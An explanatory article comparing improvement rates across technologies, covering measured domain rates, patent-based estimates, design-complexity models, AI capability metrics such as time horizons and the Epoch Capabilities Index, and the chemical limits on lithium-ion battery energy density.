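# Uneven rates of technological progress and the limits of extrapolating from consumer hardware

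## What a rate of technological progress measures

Technologies improve at very different speeds. Computing performance has doubled every couple of years for decades, while the energy that a battery holds per kilogram has risen by a few per cent a year. People often predict the future of artificial intelligence (AI) from the hardware they know best. Some expect AI to level off as phones did, since a new phone does much the same things as the one it replaces. Others expect AI to keep improving at the pace of chips, which have long been getting cheaper and faster. Both groups apply one technology's rate of progress to another, so their predictions depend on how well they understand what that rate measured.

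### Metrics, rates and doubling times

A rate of technological progress measures how fast a particular performance metric improves, not how fast the technology improves as a whole. The metric is the quantity someone chose to measure progress, such as watt-hours per kilogram for a battery or calculations per second per dollar for a processor. *Performance metrics*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, adds that a metric means little without its workload, the job the system was doing during the test, because the same processor gives different figures on different jobs.

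A phone's performance can be measured in many ways, and the metrics don't necessarily improve together. Suppose a manufacturer fits a processor that does twice as many calculations per unit of energy, then ships software that demands twice as many calculations. Calculations per second would double while battery life stayed the same, and both measurements would be correct. IEEE's *System performance* describes performance as a "multidimensional profile" and not a single number. Choosing which dimensions to measure is itself a research problem. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) had to decide how to choose the unit of analysis and the metrics within it before they could compare 28 technological domains.

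The improvement rate of a chosen metric is the percentage by which it gets better each year. If the rate r stays constant, the metric after t years is (1 + r)^t times its starting value, and its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years.

A metric that improves by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years (0.693 / 0.0488) and reaches 2.7 times its starting value after 20 years. At 40% a year, it doubles in about two years (0.693 / 0.336) and reaches 837 times its starting value after 20 years. The faster rate is eight times the slower one, but the 20-year results differ by a factor of more than 300. After one year, the two metrics stand at 1.05 and 1.40 times their starting values, a difference a buyer might notice but think little of.

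This is why analysts draw such trends on logarithmic scales. On an ordinary chart, the 40% curve looks nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply, because about half of the 20-year gain comes in the last two years. The steep rise can be mistaken for a sudden take-off, though the growth rate never changed. On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady percentage growth becomes a straight line whose slope depends only on the rate, and a bend in the line marks a real change of pace. An error that multiplies every value by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so an estimate of a metric's doubling time can be right even when the estimate of its level is badly wrong.

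Steady exponential growth is common. Magee and colleagues found that the logarithm of performance plotted against time fit a straight line well in all 28 of their domains, but the rates of improvement differed enormously.

### Components, devices, methods and capabilities

Much confusion comes from comparing rates of progress for different kinds of thing. A component is a part with a narrow job, such as a battery cell or a memory chip, and its metrics are usually physical, such as energy per kilogram or bits per dollar. A device, such as a phone, combines many components, and the demands of one can cancel out the gains of another, as happened to the faster processor's gains in the example above.

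A method is a way of doing something, such as an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure for a computer. Algorithms have no weight or factory price, so researchers often measure their progress by how much less computation they need to reach the same result. A capability is something a system can do, which for AI might be translating a contract or finding the fault in a program.

The four are loosely connected. An AI capability can grow because chips improved, because a developer bought more of the same chips, or because someone found a better training method. A chip can also improve while the capability barely changes, if another part of the system limits it. The argument from stagnant phones to stagnant AI therefore infers a capability's progress from a device's, and the argument from cheap chips to powerful AI infers it from a component's. Both arguments need a reason why the two should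 move together, and the improvement rate alone does not provide one.

Writers on technological change use two regularities to project rates of progress. Moore's law originally described the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and its generalised form holds that a technology improves exponentially with time. Wright's law instead relates progress to production, holding that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

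Neither law includes an upper limit, but real technologies often have one. An S-curve starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens as it nears a limit. Its early stretch looks almost exactly like an exponential, so the limit is very hard to estimate from early data.

### Measuring AI: inputs first

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers using huge amounts of text and other data until the model's outputs become useful. Running the model means using the trained parameters to answer a question or carry out a task.

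Training an AI system and running it both take compute, which is the amount of computation used. Researchers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is largely used once per model, whereas running the model takes compute every time, and takes more when the model works longer on a problem before answering.

Compute has a well-defined unit, and its growth is easy to plot next to the growth of chips. But compute is an input. A FLOP count measures how much work the hardware did, not whether the answer was good. Judging the answer requires a metric of capability, which is harder to measure than compute.

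### Time horizons

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. No model can score above 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them. A chart of scores on any one benchmark will therefore follow an S-curve, whether or not the underlying ability is slowing down.

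One way around the ceiling is to measure the difficulty of tasks in an outside unit. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do timed attempts at software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, averages the times of their successful attempts, and then has the AI attempt each task several times.

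The next step is a curve that relates success to task length. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the standard version assumes

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the AI's ability, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, Nguyen and Fithian give a horizon of 4 minutes.

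A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the AI works. METR points out that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and most can be scored automatically, so the human yardstick is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project.

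METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, gives a doubling time for the horizon of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These equal yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the start date. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old set gave a post-2023 doubling time of 165 days. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, by 55% and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. These revisions made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

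Errors that affect all models by the same factor do less damage, because they shift the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates of human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, a bias that would affect the slope.

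The method is also running out of long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main measure uses no outside unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. Each benchmark has an S-curve with its own difficulty and steepness, and when one flattens out, harder benchmarks can still distinguish between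 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that set out the method, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the fit used no information about dates or compute.

Epoch AI has since reported faster progress after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. In data to 1 September 2026, the best score rose by 14 points a year after their release, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without that feature.

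The 14 points are units on an arbitrary scale, and Epoch AI states that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves". It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5. It could just as well have assigned 10 and 30, which would make GPT-5's score three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instead of 15% higher, with no change in either model. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Such a scale can't support a percentage improvement rate, a doubling time or the claim that AI is twice as capable. Ratios between slopes stay the same however the two scores are assigned, so it does make sense to say that the frontier has been moving more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived.

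The time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero and can double, but the difficulty of the tasks does not necessarily double with the human time. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they object to treating equal multiples as equal achievements. The comparison with Moore's law invites that reading, even though Moore's law describes a count of physical objects and a time horizon is a statistical estimate.

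Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" depends partly on how it is measured. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. The same advance is linear in ECI points and exponential in hours.

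Workload matters as much for AI as it does for processors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. He estimated that the best models had a benchmark-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. The 26.7 hours is converted from ECI scores and is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its own measurements, and four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. The direction of the gap is still believable, because METR itself found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the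 work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

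## How widely rates of improvement differ, and why

### The measured spread

Magee and colleagues studied 28 technological domains and found that performance grows about twenty times as quickly in the fastest as in the slowest. They define a domain as a set of products, software or processes that perform one function using one body of scientific knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but they count as three domains because they rely on different science. For each domain, the researchers built metrics that divide something users want by something they must pay for or carry, such as watts per dollar for solar panels.

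They then fitted an exponential, q = q₀e^(k(t − t₀)), where q is performance at time t, q₀ is performance at a starting time t₀, and k is the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. Papers in this line of research usually give k as a percentage. Because the yearly improvement rate r equals e^k − 1, k is nearly the same as r for a slow technology but noticeably smaller for a fast one. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists k for all 28 domains, and the table below converts some of these values to r.

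| Domain | k | Yearly improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical information transmission | 65.1% | 92% | 1.1 years |
| Wireless information transmission | 50.4% | 66% | 1.4 years |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | 47.5% | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Memory chips | 43.2% | 54% | 1.6 years |
| Processor chips | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| LED lighting | 36.2% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Camera sensitivity | 15.6% | 17% | 4.4 years |
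| Solar panels | 9.5% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 7% | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 6% | 12 years |
| Milling machines | 3.4% | 3% | 20 years |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 3% | 22 years |

Over 20 years, these rates would multiply the performance of electric motors by 1.9 and that of optical transmission by about 450,000.

Technologies that store, process or send information are mostly near the top of the list, and those that convert energy or move heavy parts are mostly near the bottom. But sending information over electrical wires improved at a rate of only 14.3%, while LED lamps, which turn electricity into light, improved about as fast as processors. A phone's memory belongs to a domain where performance doubles in under two years, while its battery belongs to one where doubling takes ten.

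Electric motors have improved exponentially, as computing has, but with a smaller exponent. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* and found that information technologies improved faster than the others, but along the same kind of curve. These measurements contradict an article in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, which states that exponential growth seems "unique to computing and information technologies".

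### Rates for technologies that nobody has measured

Measuring a technology's rate of improvement requires many performance figures spread over many years, and most technologies have no such record. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate rates instead. They sorted the US patent system into 1,757 domains by finding overlaps between two classification schemes, one American and one international. The method comes from Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, who, for example, identified milling machine patents as those in both US class 409 and international class B23C.

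Patents cite earlier patents, forming a network in which some patents are more central than others. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, tested several patent statistics as predictors of improvement rates in domains where the rates were known. The best predictor was the centrality of the patents that a domain cites, which accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. Singh and his co-authors used this relationship to predict a rate for every domain.

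Most of the predicted rates are low. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that, in the published version of the study, they range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a class of systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of technologies improve at less than 25% a year. According to the preprint by Singh and colleagues, over 60% improve at less than 12.5%, and only 201 domains, about one in nine, improve faster than computer chips. Most of those 201 depend on software and algorithms.

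A small test supports the low end of this range. From patents alone, Barry and colleagues predicted an improvement rate of 1.5% a year for hybrid corn, which was not among the 28 measured domains. Field trials show its yield rising by 1.2% to 2.4% a year. But the prediction worked only with patents filed before 2008, when companies changed how they patented corn varieties, so patent statistics can shift for reasons unrelated to the technology.

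The highest predicted rates are much less certain. The fastest measured domain had a rate of 65%, so a prediction of 216% extrapolates far beyond the data. Nearly all the highest predictions are for software, and Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods. Software plausibly improves faster than chips, but the patent evidence for this is indirect.

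Patent statistics also don't explain why rates of improvement differ. They describe what inventors produced, and citing central patents doesn't cause a technology to improve. An explanation has to start from the technologies themselves.

### Products that gain from being smaller

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, proposed that every technology draws on one shared and growing stock of ideas, and that technologies differ in how much they gain from it. Total internal reflection, for example, keeps light inside a glass fibre, and engineers have used it in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting. Leaving out a sign that depends on whether smaller or larger is better, their formula is

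k = K × A / d

where K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A is the strength of a scaling effect and d is the number of parts that a typical change affects.

The stock of ideas grows exponentially because new ideas come from combining old ones. In one simulation, each idea was paired with one other per time step on average, and a quarter of the pairings produced a new idea. Since each pairing involves two ideas, the stock grew by about an eighth at every step, whatever its size. K is the same for all technologies in this model, so differences in their rates of improvement must come from A and d.

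A describes how strongly performance responds to changes in a key dimension of the product. If engineers halve the width of a transistor, the tiny switch that chips are made of, four times as many fit on the same area. Smaller transistors are also faster, use less power and are usually more reliable, so for a long time designers improved nearly every metric at once by shrinking them.

Some products work better when they are larger. Basnet and Magee cite a finding that doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%, but this can't be repeated often. Doubling the height of a ten-metre furnace ten times would make it about ten kilometres tall, whereas halving the width of a chip feature ten times takes it from ten micrometres to ten nanometres.

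Changing the size of many products improves their performance very little. A battery half as large holds about half as much energy, so its energy per kilogram stays the same unless its chemistry changes. A square metre of solar panel receives the same amount of sunlight however small its cells are. In such cases progress depends on finding better materials, and the number of suitable materials is limited.

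### Ceilings

Some metrics also have an upper limit. A solar panel cannot convert more than 100% of the light that falls on it. Around 2015, common silicon panels converted about 15%, twice as much as the first commercial module, from 1963. Their efficiency could rise less than sevenfold from there, even in theory. Processor chips, at their measured rate, improve sevenfold in just over five years, so a metric with less than a sevenfold gain left could not sustain that rate for decades.

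The ceiling applies to the metric, not the whole technology. Watts per dollar has no comparable limit, because a manufacturer can keep cutting the cost of a panel whose efficiency barely improves. This explains how solar panel efficiency could double in half a century, growing about 1.3% a year, while Magee and colleagues measured progress of about 10% a year in the same technology.

Progress in a technology often stops and later resumes. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) shows 11 long records of performance, which contain 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, identified these by eye, without statistical analysis, so the counts are rough. Still, 23 periods of progress in 11 records imply that improvement resumed about a dozen times after stopping. In some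 cases, progress stopped when one approach reached its limit and resumed with another. The article in Communications of the ACM attributes computing's long run of progress to such switches, which companies made whenever a technology reached diminishing returns. For instance, when heat stopped the rise of clock speeds, manufacturers put several processors on one chip.

### Parts that must change together

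The remaining term in Basnet and Magee's formula, d, comes from a model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009). In this model, a technology consists of n parts whose costs add up to its total cost. Changing one part also changes the costs of d − 1 others. At each step, the simulation picks a part at random, draws new random costs for it and the parts that depend on it, and keeps the new costs only if their sum is lower than before.

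With a single independent part the mathematics is short. Suppose its cost c can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely in a new draw. The draw beats the present cost with probability c, and a successful draw lands at c/2 on average, which saves c/2. The expected change per attempt is therefore

dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

where t counts attempts. In the solution, cost eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. Every success cuts the cost by the same fraction on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls.

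Successes become rare much sooner when several parts must change together. Once every part costs a tenth of its maximum, an attempt succeeds one time in 10 for an independent part and about one time in 220 for a cluster of three. At a hundredth of the maximum, the chances are one in 100 and about one in 220,000. A random change that makes one part cheaper will usually make another more expensive, and the cheaper the parts already are, the harder it is to lower their total cost.

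For the general case McNerney and colleagues derive

c(t) = c(0) × (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd))

where t₀ is a constant that depends on the design and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. In the example above γ was 1. When t is much larger than t₀, cost falls as t to the power −1/(γd). With γ = 1, a thousandfold increase in attempts then cuts the cost a thousandfold if parts are independent, about 32-fold if two must change together, and tenfold if three must. With six it cuts the cost only about threefold. These are long-run figures. A design with many parts starts slowly, and its first thousand attempts may achieve less.

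The exponent contains d but not n, so a product with a huge number of parts can improve quickly if each part affects few others. If γd = 3, the formula gives a drop in cost of about 20% with each doubling of attempts, which is typical of records that compare a product's cost with cumulative production.

Real designs are uneven, and a few badly connected parts can hold back the rest. An engineer can lower the cost of a part by changing either that part or another that affects it, so the part's rate of improvement depends on the smallest cluster through which it can improve. The part whose smallest cluster is largest becomes the bottleneck. In one simulated design of seven parts, the worst part needed a cluster of four to improve, and the next worst needed a cluster of two. The worst part came to make up most of the total cost, and the exponent fell from 1/2 to 1/4. Progress also became jerky,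 with long pauses and sudden drops in cost whenever a rare attempt on that part succeeded.

Unlike real engineers, the simulated ones learn nothing from earlier attempts. They also never redesign the product to separate its parts, which real engineers often do. The model is also hard to test directly because nobody records attempts. Researchers have to use cumulative production, spending or time instead, and they disagree about which is best.

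Even so, the model helps explain why machines that handle power improve more slowly than chips. The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee build on, pointed out that chips process information at very low power, which lets designers isolate one component electrically from the next. In an engine or a motor, neighbouring parts must match each other to transfer power efficiently. High power also produces side effects such as waste heat, and limits on weight and size push designers to make one part do several jobs. These constraints make it harder to change one part without changing others.

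Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies improve more slowly when their parts interfere with one another. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 domains and counted six words that tend to appear where inventors describe such interference, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Domains with fewer of these words per 100,000 words of patent text tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 domains.

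The study supports the idea that interlinked parts slow progress, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest word counts, and CT scanners and MRI were among the lowest, as expected under the model. Superconductors were an exception, with one of the lowest counts but a k of only 9.5%. Word counts are also a rough measure of links between parts, since patents in an old and slow field might mention "disadvantages" more often because earlier products have so many known faults.

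### Research effort and market size

Patent counts give little support to the idea that the technologies that attract the most inventors improve fastest. Barry and colleagues list 19,094 patents for combustion engines and 17,869 for electric motors, two of the slowest-improving domains. MRI had 1,778 and industrial 3D printing had 251, yet both improved faster than processor chips, which had 149,491. MIT News likewise reports that the number of patents was not a strong indicator of a technology's rate of improvement across the 1,757 domains. Patents are an imperfect measure of effort because industries differ in how readily they patent, but a strong effect should still have been visible in these counts.

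Benson and Magee found that domains with more recent patents improve faster. This could mean that young technologies still have easy improvements left. It could equally mean that rapid progress attracts inventors, which would make a fast domain's patents more recent on average.

Effort matters more for whether a technology can keep improving at the same pace. In McNerney and colleagues' model, cost falls exponentially over time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If γd = 3, the total number of attempts must grow eightfold each time cost halves. A large market helps pay for these attempts. The economist Kenneth Flamm describes how the fast-growing computer market drove the development of new chip-making technology when memory chips were the industry's highest-volume standard product.

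*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of rising effort. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity roughly every ten years.

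The steady pace of Moore's law therefore depended on a growing number of researchers. Anyone who extends the line is also assuming that the industry will keep adding researchers at about the same pace, which a logarithmic chart of chip density doesn't show. Technology as a whole follows a similar pattern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on how AI might speed up research, cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technological progress kept a roughly constant pace.

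There is no agreement on why researchers became less productive. One explanation, reflected in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, is that the easy ideas were found first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses two others: as a research community grows, its members duplicate more of each other's work, and the people it draws in are less able on average. For chips, *Below the Surface* (2026) points to atomic-scale limits and rapidly rising production costs, which arrived together and are hard to separate.

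*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, raises a more technical objection. The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on the assumption that extra research effort would otherwise have produced noticeably faster progress. If extra researchers add almost nothing, progress per researcher falls as their number rises, even when ideas are as easy to find as ever. The survey finds no support for the assumption in Bloom and colleagues' own data. The objection matters more for predicting whether doubling the research budget would speed up a technology than for estimating the cost of continuing the trend, because the number of researchers rose 18-fold under either explanation.

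The chip figures also show that counting researchers is not the same as counting attempts. Doubling every two years for four decades gives roughly a millionfold gain. Even with fully independent parts and γ = 1, McNerney and colleagues' model would require about a million times as many attempts, and 18 times as many researchers could hardly have made that many by trial and error alone. Better tools, huge production volumes and the physics of small transistors must have greatly increased the improvement each researcher produced.

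### Does Moore's law follow from physics?

A common claim is that chips and clean energy progress differently because of physics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore’s Law Doesn’t Apply to Clean Technologies*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's 1965 forecast, calls Moore's law "a consequence of fundamental physics". On this view, chips improve with time, whereas solar panels and batteries became cheaper because factories made more of them.

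The claim about chips is only half right, because physics explains why smaller transistors were worth making but did not set a timetable. Moore revised his forecast after a decade, to a doubling every two years. According to Flamm, the forecast then became a way for chip makers, their suppliers and their customers to coordinate, at first informally and later formally, through a published industry roadmap. The Council on Foreign Relations article acknowledges this influence and calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The industry also needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain the two-year doubling, which would not have been necessary if physics alone had set the pace.

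The claim about solar panels is also too strong. The article attributes their falling cost to cheaper materials, automation and less waste, all of which come with large factories. But panel efficiency has also doubled since 1963, which lowered the cost per watt because a panel that converts twice as much light needs half the area for the same power. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* lists research and development alongside learning by doing and economies of scale among the factors behind solar costs. Deliberate invention contributed to both technologies, although solar had no equivalent to the gains from shrinking.

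It is harder to tell whether progress depends on time or on production, because production usually rises over time. If cumulative production y grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as y^(−w), as in Wright's law, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is the generalised form of Moore's law. For example, if cumulative production grows by 30% a year and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 8% a year. A chart of cost alone cannot show whether time or production caused that fall.

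The two laws make different predictions only when production stops growing exponentially. In the Council on Foreign Relations' example, chip production levelled off around the end of the 1990s, but transistors kept shrinking faster than the production-based curve implied. Magee and colleagues have broader evidence for the time-based law. Plotting performance against time fit well in all of their domains, even where patents had not grown exponentially, while plotting it against the number of patents gave a high-quality fit in fewer than half.

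Patents may be a poor measure of effort, and time may fit well because many kinds of effort and borrowed knowledge accumulate over the years, so this does not mean that time itself causes improvement. Magee and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that Moore's law describes long-run progress through a series of different designs, while production-based curves may suit a single design in a single factory. Wright's original study was of the second kind because it followed the cost of building particular aircraft. Solar panels and chips have each gone through both kinds of progress, which weakens the division between chips and clean energy.

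### Famous cases and movable boundaries

The technologies people remember are mostly fast-improving ones, and so are many of those researchers measure. Of the 28 measured domains, 12 (43%) have a k above 25%, compared with fewer than one in five of all technologies in the patent-based estimates. Ten of the 28 (36%) fall below 12.5%, compared with over 60% of all technologies. If those estimates are even roughly right, a technology picked at random will tend to improve much more slowly than one picked from the literature.

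Part of the bias comes from the way researchers gather data. The comparison of 62 technologies used only sources with at least a decade of consistent figures, according to MIT News. A product that companies abandoned after five years would leave no such record, nor would one that improved too little for anyone to track. Anyone who uses successful technologies to predict how fast a new one will improve is assuming that the new one will also succeed.

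The rate also depends on where researchers draw a technology's boundary. Magee and colleagues treat incandescent lamps and LEDs as separate domains, with improvement rates (k) of 4.5% and 36.2%. If they had measured "electric lighting" instead, they would have found one technology that improved slowly for decades and then quickly once manufacturers switched to LEDs. Information transmission would show a similar jump between electrical wires, at 14.3%, and optical fibre, at 65.1%. Narrow boundaries give each domain a steady rate, but the figures then omit the switch to a better technology, which is often the largest improvement users experience.

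A boundary can also be too narrow because it covers only part of what the customer buys. Around 2015, an installed rooftop solar system cost over four times as much as its panels. Even free panels would have cut the price by less than a quarter, so the rapid progress of panels was a poor guide to the cost of rooftop electricity.

Well-known comparisons often measure one thing at the start and another at the end. *Below the Surface* contrasts the 2.7 billion dollars spent on the Human Genome Project with the price of sequencing a genome today, which is under 500 dollars, a fall by a factor of more than five million. But the first figure is the budget of a research programme that had to develop many of its own methods, and the second is the price of a routine service. Sequencing has improved very fast, with a k of 29.3% in Barry and colleagues' table. Even at that rate, a five-million-fold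 improvement would take more than fifty years, but the project finished in 2003.

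## Why batteries gain energy slowly while their cost falls fast

A popular comparison of progress in computers and batteries also measures computers by the whole machine but batteries by the pound. Big Think, an online magazine, says Fugaku, the fastest computer of 2021, was about 100 trillion times as powerful as ENIAC, the fastest of 1945. But it estimates that a Tesla battery stores only about six times as much charge per pound as a lead-acid car battery from 1920. Part of Fugaku's lead comes from its size, since it has about 159,000 processors.

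Batteries would also look far better if the comparison used whole installations. A 100-megawatt-hour storage site holds 5,000 times as much energy as a 20-kilowatt-hour car battery. A fairer comparison would also divide the computers' gain by something, such as the power they use. ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts and Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, or 200 times as much, so the gain per watt was about 500 billion times. That is still a doubling every two years, whereas a sixfold gain in a century is a doubling every 39 years. The gap is therefore enormous even though Big Think's comparison exaggerates it.

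The comparison also leaves out cost, where batteries have improved much faster than in energy. The chemistry of the cell explains the slow gain in energy better than a lack of breakthroughs in fundamental science, which Big Think blames. The lithium-ion battery was such a breakthrough, and three of its pioneers won the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

### The ceiling set by the electrodes

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes that can both hold lithium. The electrolyte between them, usually a liquid, lets lithium ions (charged atoms) through but blocks electrons. Charging moves the ions out of the positive electrode, often lithium cobalt oxide, and into the negative electrode, usually graphite. When the cell powers a phone, the ions move back, while the electrons travel through the phone's circuits. *A retrospective on lithium-ion batteries* (Xie and Lu, 2020) calls this shuttling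 "rocking-chair chemistry".

The energy a battery stores is the charge that moves multiplied by the voltage between the electrodes, and both depend on the materials. Fred Schlachter of the American Physical Society, quoted in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology*, says batteries have no Moore's law because ions and electrodes take up space and the chemical reactions fix the voltage.

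The charge that an electrode can hold per gram follows from counting atoms. Graphite needs six carbon atoms for each lithium ion. A mole of lithium ions carries 96,485 coulombs of charge, six moles of carbon weigh 72.07 grams, and one milliamp-hour (mAh) is 3.6 coulombs. Graphite's capacity is therefore

96,485 / (3.6 × 72.07) ≈ 372 mAh per gram

and no improvement in manufacturing can raise it. The same sum gives 274 mAh per gram for lithium cobalt oxide. But a cell can safely use only half of that capacity, according to *From Present Innovations to Future Potential*, a review of lithium-ion research, which leaves about 140 in practice.

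Both electrodes must hold the same charge. Storing one mAh takes 1/372 of a gram of graphite and 1/140 of a gram of cobalt oxide, so together they hold

1 / (1/372 + 1/140) ≈ 102 mAh per gram

At an average of 3.7 volts, this is about 376 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) of active material. A real cell also needs metal foils to carry the current, a separator, electrolyte and a casing. These can make up half of a cell's weight or more (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023, *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries*), so the finished cell would store at most about 190 Wh/kg. *A Moore's law for batteries?* (2010), a battery researcher's blog post, gives similar figures for the phone batteries of its time, about 360 Wh/kg in theory and 180 in the batteries sold.

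Replacing graphite with silicon raises the combined capacity of the two electrodes by only 32%, to about 135 mAh per gram. Each silicon atom can take up as many as 3.75 lithium ions, which gives silicon a capacity of 3,579 mAh per gram, nearly ten times that of graphite. But cobalt oxide makes up 73% of the active weight in the graphite cell, and the silicon cell needs just as much of it. Even a negative electrode that weighed nothing would raise the combined capacity by only 38%.

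The real gain is smaller still, because a silicon electrode slightly lowers the cell's voltage. A drop of 0.2 volts would cut the energy gain from 32% to 25%. Doubling the capacity of the positive electrode would help more, raising the total by 57%.

Manufacturers have therefore raised the limit on stored energy mainly by changing the positive electrode. By 2010 many devices already used materials with a theoretical energy of about 450 Wh/kg, and by early 2023 the best mass-produced cells, with nickel-rich positive electrodes, stored 270 Wh/kg or more. Frith and colleagues think this generation of positive electrodes is now approaching its theoretical limits. Grey and Hall (2020) warn in *Prospects for lithium-ion batteries and beyond* against assuming that conventional lithium-ion batteries are near the end of their era.

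The two views are compatible because a technology can have years of useful progress left without having room for a tenfold gain. Sony's first lithium-ion cell, from about 1991, stored around 80 Wh/kg, so its successors could improve less than fivefold before reaching the 376 Wh/kg limit for cobalt oxide and graphite. If energy density had doubled every two years from 180 Wh/kg in 2010, it would have reached 2,880 Wh/kg by 2018, nearly eight times that limit.

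### Energy against safety, life and speed

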